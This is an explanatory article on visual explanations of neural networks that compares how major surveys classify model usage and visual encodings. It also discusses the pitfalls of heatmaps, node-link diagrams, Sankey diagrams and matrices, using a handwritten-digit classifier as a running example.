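# Visual explanations of neural networks, classified by model usage and visual encoding

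## What does it mean to explain a neural network visually?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure finds the numbers that govern those steps from examples, and the resulting program may work very well even though its makers cannot say how. Visual explanation is the attempt to show some of how a network works with pictures. These include coloured overlays on the pixels that influenced the output, diagrams of the network's parts, maps that place similar inputs close together, and interactive programs that combine several of these pictures. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) lists explaining, interpreting, debugging and improving models among the purposes of such interactive programs. Surveys of the field classify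 visual explanations by their purpose and by how they are drawn, and understanding either classification requires some knowledge of what a network contains.

### A small network and the data it produces

A program that reads handwritten digits is small enough to describe completely. The one used here comes from *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Each input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 (white) and 1 (black). The network consists of neurons, units that each output one number, called the neuron's activation. The neurons form three layers. The input layer has 784 neurons that hold the pixel values, the hidden layer has 30, and the output layer has ten, one for each digit. "Hidden" only means that the layer is neither input nor output.

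Every hidden neuron receives all 784 pixel values. It multiplies each by a weight, a number that fixes how strongly and in which direction that pixel affects it, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output neurons do the same with the 30 hidden activations. Whichever output neuron has the highest activation gives the prediction.

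The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by means of a loss (the textbook's word is "cost"), a single number that measures how wrong the network is. For each training image the program compares the ten outputs with the ideal answer, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, and takes half the squared distance between the two. The loss is the average over all images. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight and bias, which give the change in the loss for a small change in that number. Training then moves every weight a little way against its slope:

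w → w − η · ∂C/∂w

Here C is the loss, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The program estimates the gradient from ten randomly chosen images at a time, and one pass through all 50,000 training images is an epoch. On 10,000 separate test images, the best of three runs classified 9,129 correctly after one epoch and peaked at 9,542 within 30 epochs.

With a learning rate of 100 instead of 3, the same network stayed at about 1,000 correct answers out of 10,000, no better than guessing, from the first epoch to the last. Someone who saw only those figures could equally suspect the learning rate, the starting weights, the number of neurons or the amount of data. They couldn't identify the cause from the score alone, which is why people want to look at more than the score.

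There is plenty more to look at. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, a survey of 67 interactive systems, point out that running and training a network generate several kinds of data from which one can compute explanations. For the digit classifier, the material open to drawing comes to this:

| Data | In the digit classifier |
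|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 pixel values per image |
| Architecture | Three layers, of 784, 30 and 10 neurons, and the connections between them |
| Weights | 23,820 weights, plus 40 biases |
| Activations | 30 hidden and 10 output values per image |
| Gradients | One slope per weight and bias at each training step; also, on request, one per pixel |
| Predictions | Ten output values per image, and the digit with the highest |
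| Performance over time | The loss, and the number of correct test images, after each epoch |

In training, gradients measure how the loss changes with the weights. To explain a prediction, researchers more often hold the weights fixed and measure how an output changes with each pixel. A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change there would change the output a lot, which is one way to estimate how much that pixel mattered.

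Most of the networks in the following sections are deep, meaning they have two or more hidden layers, and many that work on images are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called the kernel slides across the image and computes one value at each position. These values form another grid, called an activation map. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes early layers as picking out simple features such as edges, and later layers as picking out more complex ones such as car headlights. An activation map is already laid out like a picture, which may be partly why image classifiers have attracted so much work on visual explanation.

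None of this data is an explanation by itself. Someone could read all 23,820 weights of the digit classifier without understanding how it recognizes digits. The textbook supposes that one hidden neuron detects part of the loop in a 0 and three others detect the rest, but notes that the network need not work this way. Someone has to examine the neurons to find out whether it does.

### Kinds of explanation

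A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the classifier labelled a particular 9 as a 4. A global explanation concerns the model over many inputs, often a whole dataset. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers from the main language-processing conferences of the previous seven years. It included only explanations that justify a model's predictions and left out work on understanding a model's behaviour in general. Of the 50 papers, 46 gave local explanations, a ratio that reflects this selection rule at least as much as the field.

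Methods also differ in when the explanation arises. Post hoc methods explain a network that was not designed to be explainable, by computing gradients or by altering the input and observing the output. Self-explaining models have a built-in part that produces an explanation along with the answer. One such part is a set of prototypes, which are stored representations of typical samples that the model compares with each new input. Another is attention, a mechanism that computes new weights for each input to determine how strongly a layer draws on each part of it. La Rosa and colleagues note that these built-in parts do not yet explain the whole path from input to output. Danilevsky and colleagues, who count attention as self-explaining, add that researchers still dispute how much it explains.

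La Rosa and colleagues further sort explanations into five categories by what a person wants to know. The example is again the 9 that the classifier labels as a 4.

*Feature attribution* shows where in the image the answer came from by scoring each part of the input, here each pixel, for its contribution to the output. Attribution is usually local, though one can also aggregate scores over many images.

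Methods for *learned features* show what the network learned in training, rather than how it handles a particular image. They link a neuron, a group of neurons or a layer to the patterns it has come to respond to, for example by collecting the images that produce its highest activations. These methods could test the textbook's guess about pieces of a loop. Unlike global attribution, they don't link patterns to predictions, so a neuron may respond strongly to loops even if loops decide very few answers.

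*Explanation by example* can show which training samples the model treats as similar to the current one. A search might return a handful of 4s whose activations resemble those of the misread 9, and the viewer then has to work out what the images have in common.

A *counterfactual* is an input as close as possible to the current one that receives a different prediction, so it shows what change would alter the answer. Here it might be the same 9 with a small gap in its loop closed. Counterfactuals matter most when the person affected can act on them, for example after being refused a loan.

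*Model behaviour* covers how the model reacts to a set of similar inputs or to an entire dataset. For example, it includes whether a classifier confuses 9s with 4s in general or only when the handwriting slants.

Four of these categories were already familiar in research on explanation. La Rosa and colleagues added the fifth, model behaviour, after studying what the interactive systems did. They also separated counterfactuals from examples, which some other taxonomies group together because both show the user inputs similar to the current one. The separation seems right, since asking what an input resembles is different from asking what would change the answer. Model behaviour is harder to define. Its methods search for patterns in activations, rely on the user's interactions, and often borrow from the other four categories, so the label describes a purpose more than a kind of computation.

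### The method, the encoding and the system

An explanation such as a heatmap over a photograph is better treated as the product of separate decisions than as a single thing. An explanation method computes a result, such as a list of scores. A visual encoding turns that result into marks with visible properties such as position, length or colour. An interactive system shows a person one or more of these drawings and lets them select, filter and change things.

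Danilevsky and colleagues clearly separate the method from the encoding. In their view, scientists and engineers derive the "raw explanation", and user interface designers should ideally decide how to present it. For example, a set of attention scores can appear as plain numbers or as a heatmap. But readers can easily confuse the method with the encoding, because every paper in the survey that computed feature importance also used a saliency display, which highlights the important parts, and the survey uses "saliency" for both a way of computing scores and a way of showing them.

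*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) defines attribution as a function that takes a text of n words or symbols and returns n numbers. The definition does not include colour. If four words from a review in the study, "Great", "Service", "Thanks" and "Don", had scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 (invented here), a designer could draw those scores in at least three ways.

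- As a heatmap, the scores become a row of four equal cells. "Great" gets the darkest cell, and the cells for "Service" and "Don" have the same shade and the same size.
- As a bar chart, they become four bars of equal width, and the bars for "Service" and "Don" reach the same height.
- As coloured text, each word stands on a tinted background. "Service" and "Don" again share a shade, but "Service" has seven letters and "Don" has three, so in a fixed-width font one word carries more than twice as much colour as the other.

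(Many papers call coloured text a heatmap as well. The difference that matters here is whether the coloured area depends on the length of the word.)

The extra colour affects readers. Schuff and colleagues asked 50 crowdworkers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how important a given word in coloured text had been to a model. Across the 7,500 ratings, longer words received higher scores than their colour warranted, up to a length of about eight letters, after which the effect reversed. Word length also influenced ratings in a German version of the study and in another English one, but this influence disappeared when they drew the scores as bars. The strength of the colour still had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people were mostly reading the display as intended. But the distortion came from how the scores were drawn, so improving the attribution method would not have removed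 it.

A good encoding can also display bad scores. In that first study, the scores were random numbers with no model behind them, but the coloured sentences still looked presentable. Readers can't tell from a good encoding alone whether the scores are good.

The data also restricts the choice of encoding. For the digit classifier, an attribution method returns 784 scores, one for each pixel. A heatmap laid over the image lets readers see at once whether the high scores follow the pen stroke. A chart of 784 bars would show the same scores without the spatial arrangement needed to interpret them.

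A system also lets the user interact with the drawing. VisLRPDesigner, one of the programs in La Rosa and colleagues' survey, uses a visual encoding that colours pixels orange where they counted towards a prediction and blue where they counted against it. The user can brush over pixels to remove them, then check whether the network responds as expected from the scores.

### What visual analytics adds to a picture

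Such work is usually called visual analytics, which combines automatic computation with interactive graphics so that a person can explore and test ideas about data or a model. Simpler tools don't offer this. Choo and Liu (2018) observe in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* that the toolkits supplied with programming libraries plot the loss as a line and activations as histograms, and that people still struggle to meaningfully understand what a model is doing from these plots.

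Designers often follow Shneiderman's rule from *The eyes have it* (1996): "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". The overview in CNN Explainer, a teaching program, shows every neuron of a convolutional network as a small square containing a heatmap of its output. Clicking a square opens an animation of the kernels sliding over the previous layer's maps, and a further view shows the arithmetic for a selected patch. Showing all the arithmetic at once would overwhelm a learner. For larger networks, an overview that draws everything also shows too much to take in, and La Rosa and colleagues cite a revised version of the rule in which the computer first analyses the data and displays only what is important.

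Filtering is most useful when the views are linked, so that a selection in one changes what the others show. Choo and Liu describe LSTMVis, a program for networks that process text one word at a time. It draws the activation of each hidden neuron as a line running along the sentence. A user selects a phrase, say "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The program finds the neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold and lists other phrases on which the same neurons are highly active. If the user guessed that these neurons respond to noun phrases, a list of other noun phrases would support the guess, while a jumble would count against it. A printed chart of the same lines could suggest the guess but wouldn't let the user test it.

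## How do the main surveys define model usage and visual approach?

The pairing of "model usage" with "visual approach" comes from Alicioglu and Sun (2022), in *A survey of visual analytics for Explainable Artificial Intelligence methods*. They reviewed 55 papers that use visual analytics to interpret neural networks, and separated those that use explainable-AI methods from those that don't. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for explaining what a model does, such as algorithms that compute attribution scores. A paper whose program only plots activations would presumably belong to the second group. The first group was far smaller, and Alicioglu and Sun reviewed both groups for model usage and visual approach.

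In the main surveys, model usage means the techniques that people use to explain neural networks. Visual approach means how they use visualisation to represent data and architecture, analyse performance, and give local and global explanations.

This definition of model usage does not depend on a visualisation's purpose, so a gradient heatmap has the same model usage whether a student uses it to learn about convolution or an engineer uses it to find a fault. Visual approach covers both what someone draws, such as the architecture, and how they draw it. Alicioglu and Sun mention purposes in their introduction, where they credit visual analytics with helping people to understand, diagnose and steer models. They do not sort visualisations by their stage in a network's life, but other surveys do, and these divide the field in quite different ways.

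### What a visualisation is for

Choo and Liu name three directions in explainable deep learning. Understanding means explaining the reasons for predictions and the inner workings of the model. Debugging means finding and fixing the defects of a model that performs badly or fails to converge. Refinement or steering means interactively adding an expert's knowledge to the model. They discuss teaching tools under a separate heading and note that most of these tools handle only simple models and remain far from real problems.

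Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, place nearly the same three activities in the middle of a longer sequence. A machine-learning project, as they describe it, prepares its data, builds a model and then deploys it, and they sorted 259 papers accordingly:

- Before model building: 37 papers, of which 31 concern the quality of the data and six the choice of input features.
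- During model building: 78 papers, with 30 on understanding, 19 on diagnosis and 29 on steering.
- After model building: 144 papers on exploring a model's output.

These figures add up to 259, so each paper belongs to exactly one category. The largest group has little to do with explaining networks. TextFlow, for example, draws the topics in a collection of documents as rivers that split and merge, and Yuan and colleagues note that such programs usually leave out the model's inner workings. Most visual analytics papers in their sample concern the time after a model is finished, but it would be misleading to report this as a finding about neural networks.

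Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, keep understanding, diagnosis and refinement as overall goals, but ask what people do with data to reach them. They arrived at six tasks by collecting the verbs from the passages in which papers list their requirements:

- *Present*: turn data into something visible.
- *Explore*: search the data without a fixed goal.
- *Compare*: look for differences between inputs, groups of inputs or models.
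- *Assess*: check the quality of the input, the model's performance or its biases.
- *Generate*: make new inputs, either to probe the model or to train it further.
- *Improve*: correct the features or the labels.

They classify papers by these tasks and by five types of input data: tables, sequences such as text, arrays such as images, graphs, and mixtures of these types. A paper can fall under several tasks.

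The two schemes can classify the same program very differently. DataDebugger, for example, lets people correct wrong labels in a training set. Yuan and colleagues place it before model building because it deals with data, while Wang and colleagues class it as improving data, which they count as refining the model. Both placements are reasonable, since an engineer would often discover the bad labels only after training a classifier and then go back to fix them.

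Understanding, diagnosis and refinement recur in these three surveys, but Shixia Liu co-wrote all three. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the field naturally divides this way than agreement among three independent surveys would be.

Hohman and colleagues organise their survey around six questions. To paraphrase their made-up example, a developer (who) working on an urban planning problem (where) looks at the activations of a convolutional network (what) in a scatter plot (how) after training (when) to interpret what the network has learned (why). Their four answers to "why" are interpreting and explaining models, debugging and improving them, comparing and selecting them, and teaching. They list only two answers to "when", during training and after it.

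The surveys classify model selection differently. Hohman and colleagues separate it from debugging because the candidate models may all work already, and the person only has to choose the best. Yuan and colleagues count selection from a group of models as steering. Hohman and colleagues' separation seems more natural because picking a model doesn't change any of the candidates.

La Rosa and colleagues base their five categories, from feature attribution to model behaviour, on what a person wants to know. They separately record the stage at which a system works with a model (training or testing) and the kind of interaction it allows. Under "passive observation", a user can browse, filter and select but can't change the input or the model. "Interactive input observation" lets the user edit the input, for instance by deleting pixels, and "interactive model observation" lets the user alter the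 model, for instance by switching off neurons. The survey therefore treats steering as something a user can do while looking at an explanation, rather than as a separate category.

The five columns of the table below combine stages in a network's life cycle with the distinction between explaining what a network has learned and explaining one of its predictions. No survey uses exactly these columns, and some entries are approximate. The table omits Alicioglu and Sun's survey because that survey does not define model usage as a set of stages.

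| Survey | Teaching, design and training | Showing what was learned | Explaining a prediction | Diagnosis | Correction and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choo and Liu | Educational use, outside the three directions | Understanding | Understanding | Debugging | Refinement or steering |
| Hohman and colleagues | Teaching concepts; comparing and selecting models | Interpretability and explainability | Interpretability and explainability | Debugging and improving models | Debugging and improving models |
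| Yuan and colleagues | Data and feature quality; no category for teaching | Model understanding | Model understanding | Model diagnosis | Model steering |
| Wang and colleagues | No category | Present, explore, compare | Present, explore, compare, generate | Assess, compare | Generate, improve |
| La Rosa and colleagues | Training as a recorded phase; teaching tools left out | Learned features, model behaviour | Feature attribution, explanation by example, counterfactuals | Model behaviour, where it traces the causes of errors | Interactive model observation |

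Most of these schemes use the same terms for showing what a network has learned and for explaining one of its predictions. Only La Rosa and colleagues separate the two clearly enough to count each, and even their feature attribution category includes some global methods. Choo and Liu separate diagnosis from correction, as do Yuan and colleagues, but Hohman and colleagues do not.

### How the surveys record the drawing

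Fewer surveys classify the visualizations themselves. The surveys by Choo and Liu and by Yuan and colleagues describe charts as they come up but do not classify anything by chart type.

Wang and colleagues first planned to classify what people do with the data by grouping papers by technique, such as node-link diagrams (shapes joined by lines) and scatter plots. They dropped this plan because the same techniques serve any kind of data analysis, so the groups were not specific to machine learning. That objection is fair, since a scatter plot of activations uses the same encoding as a scatter plot of house prices. But without those groups, their survey of 143 papers doesn't show which encodings go with which uses.

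They also abandoned two plans for classifying the data. The first sorted systems by whether they showed a model's input, intermediate or output data, but nearly every system showed input and output, so only the intermediate data separated them, into two groups. The second sorted data into structured and unstructured, but almost all of it was unstructured.

Hohman and colleagues' survey gives six answers to its "how" question, which mix encodings, ways of working and explanation methods. Node-link diagrams, line charts and scatter plots are encodings, although the survey groups scatter plots with dimensionality reduction, which converts data with many variables to two or three dimensions. Analysing particular inputs and experimenting interactively are ways of working. Algorithms for attribution and feature visualisation are explanation methods. The heatmap, perhaps the most familiar picture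 in the field, is included under attribution algorithms and has no separate entry, so a count of encodings based on the six answers would omit it.

La Rosa and colleagues keep the encoding apart from the method. They group charts by the data that the charts suit:

- numbers, which go into bar charts, line charts or heatmaps;
- data with many variables, which go into scatter plots, tables or parallel coordinates;
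- hierarchies and relations, which go into node-link diagrams or treemaps;
- text, which goes into word clouds or annotated sentences.

They also note whether a system uses a standard chart or a custom design. This scheme is the easiest of those described here for finding out how often people draw a given explanation in a given way.

### Which papers get in

La Rosa and colleagues spent five months assembling their sample. They searched the main indexes by keyword, followed up the papers in three earlier surveys (by Alicioglu and Sun, Hohman and colleagues, and Choo and Liu), and went through ten years of the relevant journals, conferences and workshops. They found 196 papers and narrowed these to 67.

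To stay in, a paper had to present a visual analytics system with which the user can actively interact. The system had to involve a deep network, or its makers had to have tested it on one. And its aim had to be to explain what the model has learned, why or how it makes a prediction, or which parts of the input matter most. La Rosa and colleagues then list seven kinds of work that these rules leave out:

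- systems that apply to any model, but that nobody has tested on deep networks;
- systems that focus on embeddings (representations of words, images or other items as lists of numbers), since these often come from algorithms outside deep learning;
- educational systems that focus on simplified simulations rather than real applications;
- static visualisations;
- systems that only assess and present a model's performance;
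- analytic or visual techniques for explaining deep networks that nobody has built into a visual analytics system;
- systems that find bugs or other problems without connecting them to what the network has learned, for example by calling a model biased on the strength of a metric alone.

They add that they leave out work on monitoring and improving a network's performance, because it doesn't help to explain the network's behaviour.

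These rules affect every count taken from the 67 systems. They exclude TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors adjust and train a tiny network, which Hohman and colleagues use as one of their main examples of teaching. CNN Explainer is excluded for the same reason, as is Embedding Projector, which plots embeddings in two or three dimensions and which Choo and Liu present as a debugging aid. FairVis, which compares a model's accuracy across groups of people, illustrates bias analysis for Wang and colleagues but falls under the last exclusion. If the 67 systems include hardly any teaching tools or performance monitors, that reflects only what La Rosa and colleagues chose to survey.

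The boundary of the educational rule is also unclear. In ShapeShop, users pick a few simple shapes, train a small network on them and view images of what it learned. Hohman and colleagues describe it among tools for people who aren't deep learning experts. La Rosa and colleagues kept it, though it's hard to see how it differs from a simplified simulation.

Other surveys use different inclusion rules. Hohman and colleagues include novel static graphics from research on AI and computer vision, and they searched preprints, workshops, the online journal *Distill* and company blogs as well as the usual journals. Their overview table lists 38 representative works. Yuan and colleagues reviewed ten years of papers from eight visualisation venues and added representative works from elsewhere. Their 259 papers cover all of machine learning, including decision trees and statistical models of topics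 in text, so percentages of that total don't describe work on neural networks alone.

Wang and colleagues searched six visualisation venues for papers published from 2016 to 2022. They selected 591 candidates by title and kept 555 after reading the abstracts and introductions. They then removed papers that used machine learning to improve visualisation, rather than the reverse, which left 180. Finally, they removed position papers and conceptual frameworks, which don't operate on any data, and studies that dealt only with a model's architecture or settings. Of the remaining 143 papers, 81 concern deep learning and 62 concern either older kinds of model or any model at all. The last step excluded work such as Net2Vis, a program that draws diagrams of convolutional networks for publication, so the sample will understate how much people use visualisation in designing networks.

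Some of these differences come from how the surveys define "explain". Alicioglu and Sun connect explainability mainly with a model's inner workings. La Rosa and colleagues use the term for any method that helps people understand, trust and manage an AI system, and they take no position on how explainability differs from interpretability. Hohman and colleagues complain that the lack of an agreed definition makes explanations hard to classify. La Rosa and colleagues also describe Alicioglu and Sun's survey as covering all of explainable AI, although Alicioglu and Sun state that they limited it to neural networks.

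### One program under six schemes

LSTMVis is a useful test case because all six surveys cite it. It displays recurrent networks, which carry a set of activations, called the hidden state, from each word of a text to the next. The program draws these activations as lines and searches for phrases that activate the same neurons.

| Survey | Where it places LSTMVis |
|---|---|
| Choo and Liu | An early effort to understand recurrent networks |
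| Hohman and colleagues | Debugging and improving models; model users; groups of inputs; after training |
| Yuan and colleagues | During model building; model understanding; centred on individual inputs |
| Alicioglu and Sun | Diagnosing, to judge from the order of the references in their introduction |
| Wang and colleagues | Sequential data; presenting single inputs; exploring from the detail outwards |
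| La Rosa and colleagues | Explanation by example, counterfactuals and model behaviour; for trainers |

Two of these surveys treat the program as a tool for understanding models, and two others treat it as a tool for finding faults. Its design supports both uses. Someone might select "a little prince" to see whether a group of neurons responds to noun phrases, and someone else might run the same search because the model keeps getting noun phrases wrong. In a case like this, the label for a program's use probably reflects what its makers emphasised or what struck the person classifying it.

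Yuan and colleagues place LSTMVis during model building, while Hohman and colleagues place it after training. The two placements are compatible because Yuan and colleagues' "model building" extends beyond training to include studying and correcting a model before its release. LSTMVis takes a network that has already been trained, so it does not belong with the tools that monitor a network as it learns.

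The surveys also give different names to the same picture, the display of activations in LSTMVis. Choo and Liu call it a set of line graphs. Yuan and colleagues call it parallel coordinates, a chart with one vertical axis for each variable and each record drawn as a line across all of them. La Rosa and colleagues also list LSTMVis under parallel coordinates. The picture is a line chart of each neuron's activation if the words of the sentence are treated as moments in time, and a parallel coordinates plot if each word is treated as a variable and each neuron as a record. Both descriptions are correct, but someone counting encodings has to pick one.

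La Rosa and colleagues' placement of LSTMVis under explanation by example and counterfactuals is the hardest to follow. Explanation by example fits well, because LSTMVis finds phrases in a dataset that are similar to the one a user selects. Counterfactuals fit less well, because a counterfactual must receive a different prediction, and the search that Choo and Liu describe looks only for phrases that activate the same neurons. Learned features would seem a natural category too, since the user is trying to find out what those neurons respond to. Under that heading they discuss RNNVis, which links groups of hidden neurons to clusters of words, but not LSTMVis. A count of systems that show what a network has learned could easily include one of these programs and miss the other.

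The surveys also had to decide whom LSTMVis is for. The paper that introduced it divided users into architects (who design new networks), trainers (who apply existing ones) and end users. La Rosa and colleagues adopted this division and assigned each system to the least expert group that could use and fully understand it, so they assigned LSTMVis to trainers. Hohman and colleagues list it for "model users", whom they describe as novices in neural networks, whereas La Rosa and colleagues' trainers have a background in deep learning. Hohman and colleagues also cite LSTMVis elsewhere in their survey among the systems that help developers debug their models. Their user groups can overlap, so the two classifications are consistent, but the overlap makes a count of tools for each group hard to interpret.

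### How people assigned the categories

Classifying papers involves many judgement calls, so it would help to know how often two people classified the same paper the same way. Researchers often report this as Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two coders with the agreement expected by chance. Hohman, Yuan, Wang and La Rosa and their colleagues all describe how they worked, but none of the four descriptions includes kappa or any other measure of agreement.

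The surveys differ in how much they report about their review process. Hohman and colleagues list what they recorded for each work, including its contributions, its design process and whether its code was open, but not how many people read each work for the survey. Yuan and colleagues report that three doctoral students, each with more than two years' experience in visual analytics, selected the papers by title and then by abstract, checking the full text when they were unsure.

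At least two members of La Rosa's team read each paper and described it on 38 dimensions in nine groups, which range from the type of model and the charts to the intended users and the evaluation. Two experts in visual analytics and one in explainable deep learning rated how visually rich each system was. Three members judged whether published code was easy to use, reproduce and extend, and settled each point by majority vote, which doesn't show how many decisions were close.

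La Rosa and colleagues' results don't seem perfectly consistent, since they count 18 systems in the model behaviour category when analysing users but 13 when analysing visualisation. This category has the loosest definition of the five, so readers may have been most likely to disagree about it.

Wang and colleagues are the most open about the problem. They acknowledge that some of their coding was subjective, such as whether to count a paper under "improve" if it mainly compares models but briefly shows a small improvement to one of them. They published a spreadsheet briefly explaining the categories chosen for each of the 143 papers, and invited readers to suggest different ones. Readers can therefore look up a particular decision and challenge it, though the spreadsheet doesn't measure agreement.

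## Which visual encodings are used, and what does each show?

Chart names describe an encoding only roughly, as the two names for the lines in LSTMVis suggest. A more exact description gives the drawing's marks, which are the points, lines and areas on the screen, and their properties. La Rosa and colleagues, following the cartographer Jacques Bertin, list position, length, area, shape, angle and colour among these properties. In a scatter plot of activations, for example, each image is a point, two numbers set the point's position, and the image's label may set its colour.

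People generally judge position and length more precisely than area or depth of colour, so designers would ideally use position to show the most important number. But a screen has only two dimensions, and the data often already takes up both. In a photograph, for example, each pixel's position is fixed, so designers have to use colour to show its score.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows each number in a grid as a shade. Laid over an image, it makes high attribution scores or activations easy to locate, but exact amounts are harder to judge. Few people could tell from the shades whether one pixel scored twice as high as another.

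The shade also depends on how the program scales the scores first. A common choice is min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

Scaling each image's heatmap separately hides differences in the size of scores between images. Suppose four regions of one image have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the same regions of another have scores of 0, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008. Scaled separately, both sets become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the heatmaps are identical even though the second image's scores are a hundred times weaker. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this problem and recommends one scaling value for the whole set of images, such as the largest score in any image or the 99th percentile. On the first image's scale, the second image's highest score becomes 0.01 and its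 heatmap is correctly almost blank. A shared scale only works within a single attribution method, because different methods produce scores of very different sizes.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) maps where a concept occurs in an image. Its tests used 200 images containing a tag and 200 images of the same class without it. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially raised the activation on the images without the tag.

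Outliers cause other problems. If one pixel scores 50 and the rest score below 1, min-max scaling puts the rest below about 0.02, and the map is nearly black apart from one dot. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, deals with this by capping scores at the 99th percentile. An unusually low score has the opposite effect. If most scores lie between 0 and 1 but one is −9, a score of 0 becomes 0.9 and the whole image looks important. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports such cases in class activation maps (coarse heatmaps of the regions that support a label), where nearly the entire image counted as the object.

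Many programs also discard the sign of the scores, so a pixel that counted strongly against the prediction gets the same shade as one that counted strongly for it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares signed and unsigned maps and shows that they highlight noticeably different regions of the same input. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) still takes absolute values, then scales every map from 0 to 1 before computing its metrics. This suits its purpose of comparing where the scores lie rather than how large they are, but it would be a poor way to show one prediction to a person. A diverging colour scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on either side, keeps the sign.

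Some methods multiply each score by the pixel's own value, which tends to give a sharper picture. The sharpness may come from the photograph. *SmoothGrad* points out that an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the scores contain none, and that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) argues against the multiplication because it artificially enhances the picture. It would be a bad choice for the digit classifier, where white pixels have the value 0. The white gap at the top of an open 4 is one of the main things that distinguish it from a 9, and the multiplication would leave that gap blank however much it had affected the output.

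### Node-link diagrams and flow diagrams

The shapes in a node-link diagram may stand for neurons, whole layers or single operations. In diagrams of neurons, as Hohman and colleagues describe, the colour or thickness of a line often encodes the sign and size of a weight. A reader can follow a path through a small network, or notice that a connection skips a layer. The vertical position of a neuron usually means nothing. Shuffling the neurons in a fully connected hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change any output, so neighbours on the screen may have nothing in common.

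These diagrams fail quickly as networks grow. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. With layers of 784, 128, 64 and 10 neurons, which is small by current standards, the number of connections is:

784 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 100,352 + 8,192 + 640 = 109,184

On a screen 1,000 pixels high, the 8,192 lines between the two hidden layers alone average about eight per row of pixels. Hohman and colleagues call the result a "hairball". They describe remedies such as removing the most connected nodes and drawing them separately, or bundling lines that run between similar groups.

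Suppose a program groups the neurons in each hidden layer into five clusters with similar activations. At most 5 × 5 = 25 bundles then replace the 8,192 lines, and each bundle stands for about 330 connections on average. However, 3,920 lines still connect the 784 input pixels to the first five clusters. Merging the pixels into 49 squares of 4 by 4 would reduce these to 245. With the 50 lines from the last clusters to the ten outputs, the entire diagram would have 320 lines.

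Grouping hides much of the network's detail. Each bundle has a single thickness and colour, which might come from the average of its weights. If half the weights are 0.5 and the other half are −0.5, the average is zero, and the diagram shows no connection between two clusters that affect each other strongly. Grouping also hides any neuron whose role differs from the rest of its cluster. *NeurFlow*, a method for studying groups of neurons, is motivated by the problem that one neuron can encode several unrelated features, which a diagram can't show if it assigns each neuron to exactly one cluster. The clusters also depend on which inputs produced the activations, so neurons that behave alike on neat handwriting might not do so on smudged handwriting.

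The idea of drawing clusters of neurons goes back at least to *Reduction of Visual Information in Neural Network Learning Visualization* (2008). More recently, in *Visual Analytics in Explaining Neural Networks with Neuron Clustering*, Alicioglu and Sun (2024) designed a compact view that groups hidden neurons with similar activations and lets the user inspect the clusters in detail. They tried it on one tabular dataset of fetal heart recordings and report 54% less visual clutter among neurons and 88.7% less among connections.

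The abstract gives these percentages without defining clutter. If clutter means the number of lines, about one in nine was left. If it means how crowded the picture looks, the percentages can't be converted into a number of lines. Either way, the reduction wouldn't establish that readers understood the network better.

Alicioglu and Sun also compared three clustering algorithms, using silhouette scores to measure how well separated the clusters were. In the first hidden layer, k-means produced five clusters (0.632), mean shift six (0.60) and hierarchical clustering four (0.630). The scores for k-means and hierarchical clustering were almost equal, so there was little reason to prefer five clusters to four. But a reader who sees five neat groups on the screen could easily think the network has five parts.

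Flow diagrams, usually called Sankey diagrams, replace the lines with bands whose width represents an amount. They work very well for counts. If 960 out of 1,000 handwritten 9s receive the label 9 and 40 receive the label 4, the band splits into two parts whose widths add up to the original. La Rosa and colleagues found customised Sankey diagrams in systems that display attention and in others that summarise groups of neurons. Bands suggest that whatever flows in must flow out again, which isn't true of activations, and a negative weight would need a negative width. Attention fits only partly, because the weights with which one word draws on the others add up to 1, but the total that a word receives from the others can be anything from almost nothing to far more than 1.

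### Matrices

A matrix shows each pair of items as a cell, so it has no crossing lines. The 8,192 weights between the hidden layers fit into a grid of 128 by 64 cells, which takes up only 512 by 256 pixels if each cell is four pixels square. The reader can look up any pair and spot blocks of similar values. Following a path through several layers is harder than in a node-link diagram because each pair of layers needs its own matrix.

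Blocks appear in a matrix only if similar rows are next to each other. A digit classifier's confusion matrix has one row for each correct digit and one column for each predicted digit, and its cells count how often each combination occurred. If the classifier mostly confuses 4s, 7s and 9s, the errors are scattered when the digits are in numerical order but form a block when those three are side by side. Sorting can also produce patterns that mean little, because a clustering algorithm will find some order even in random numbers.

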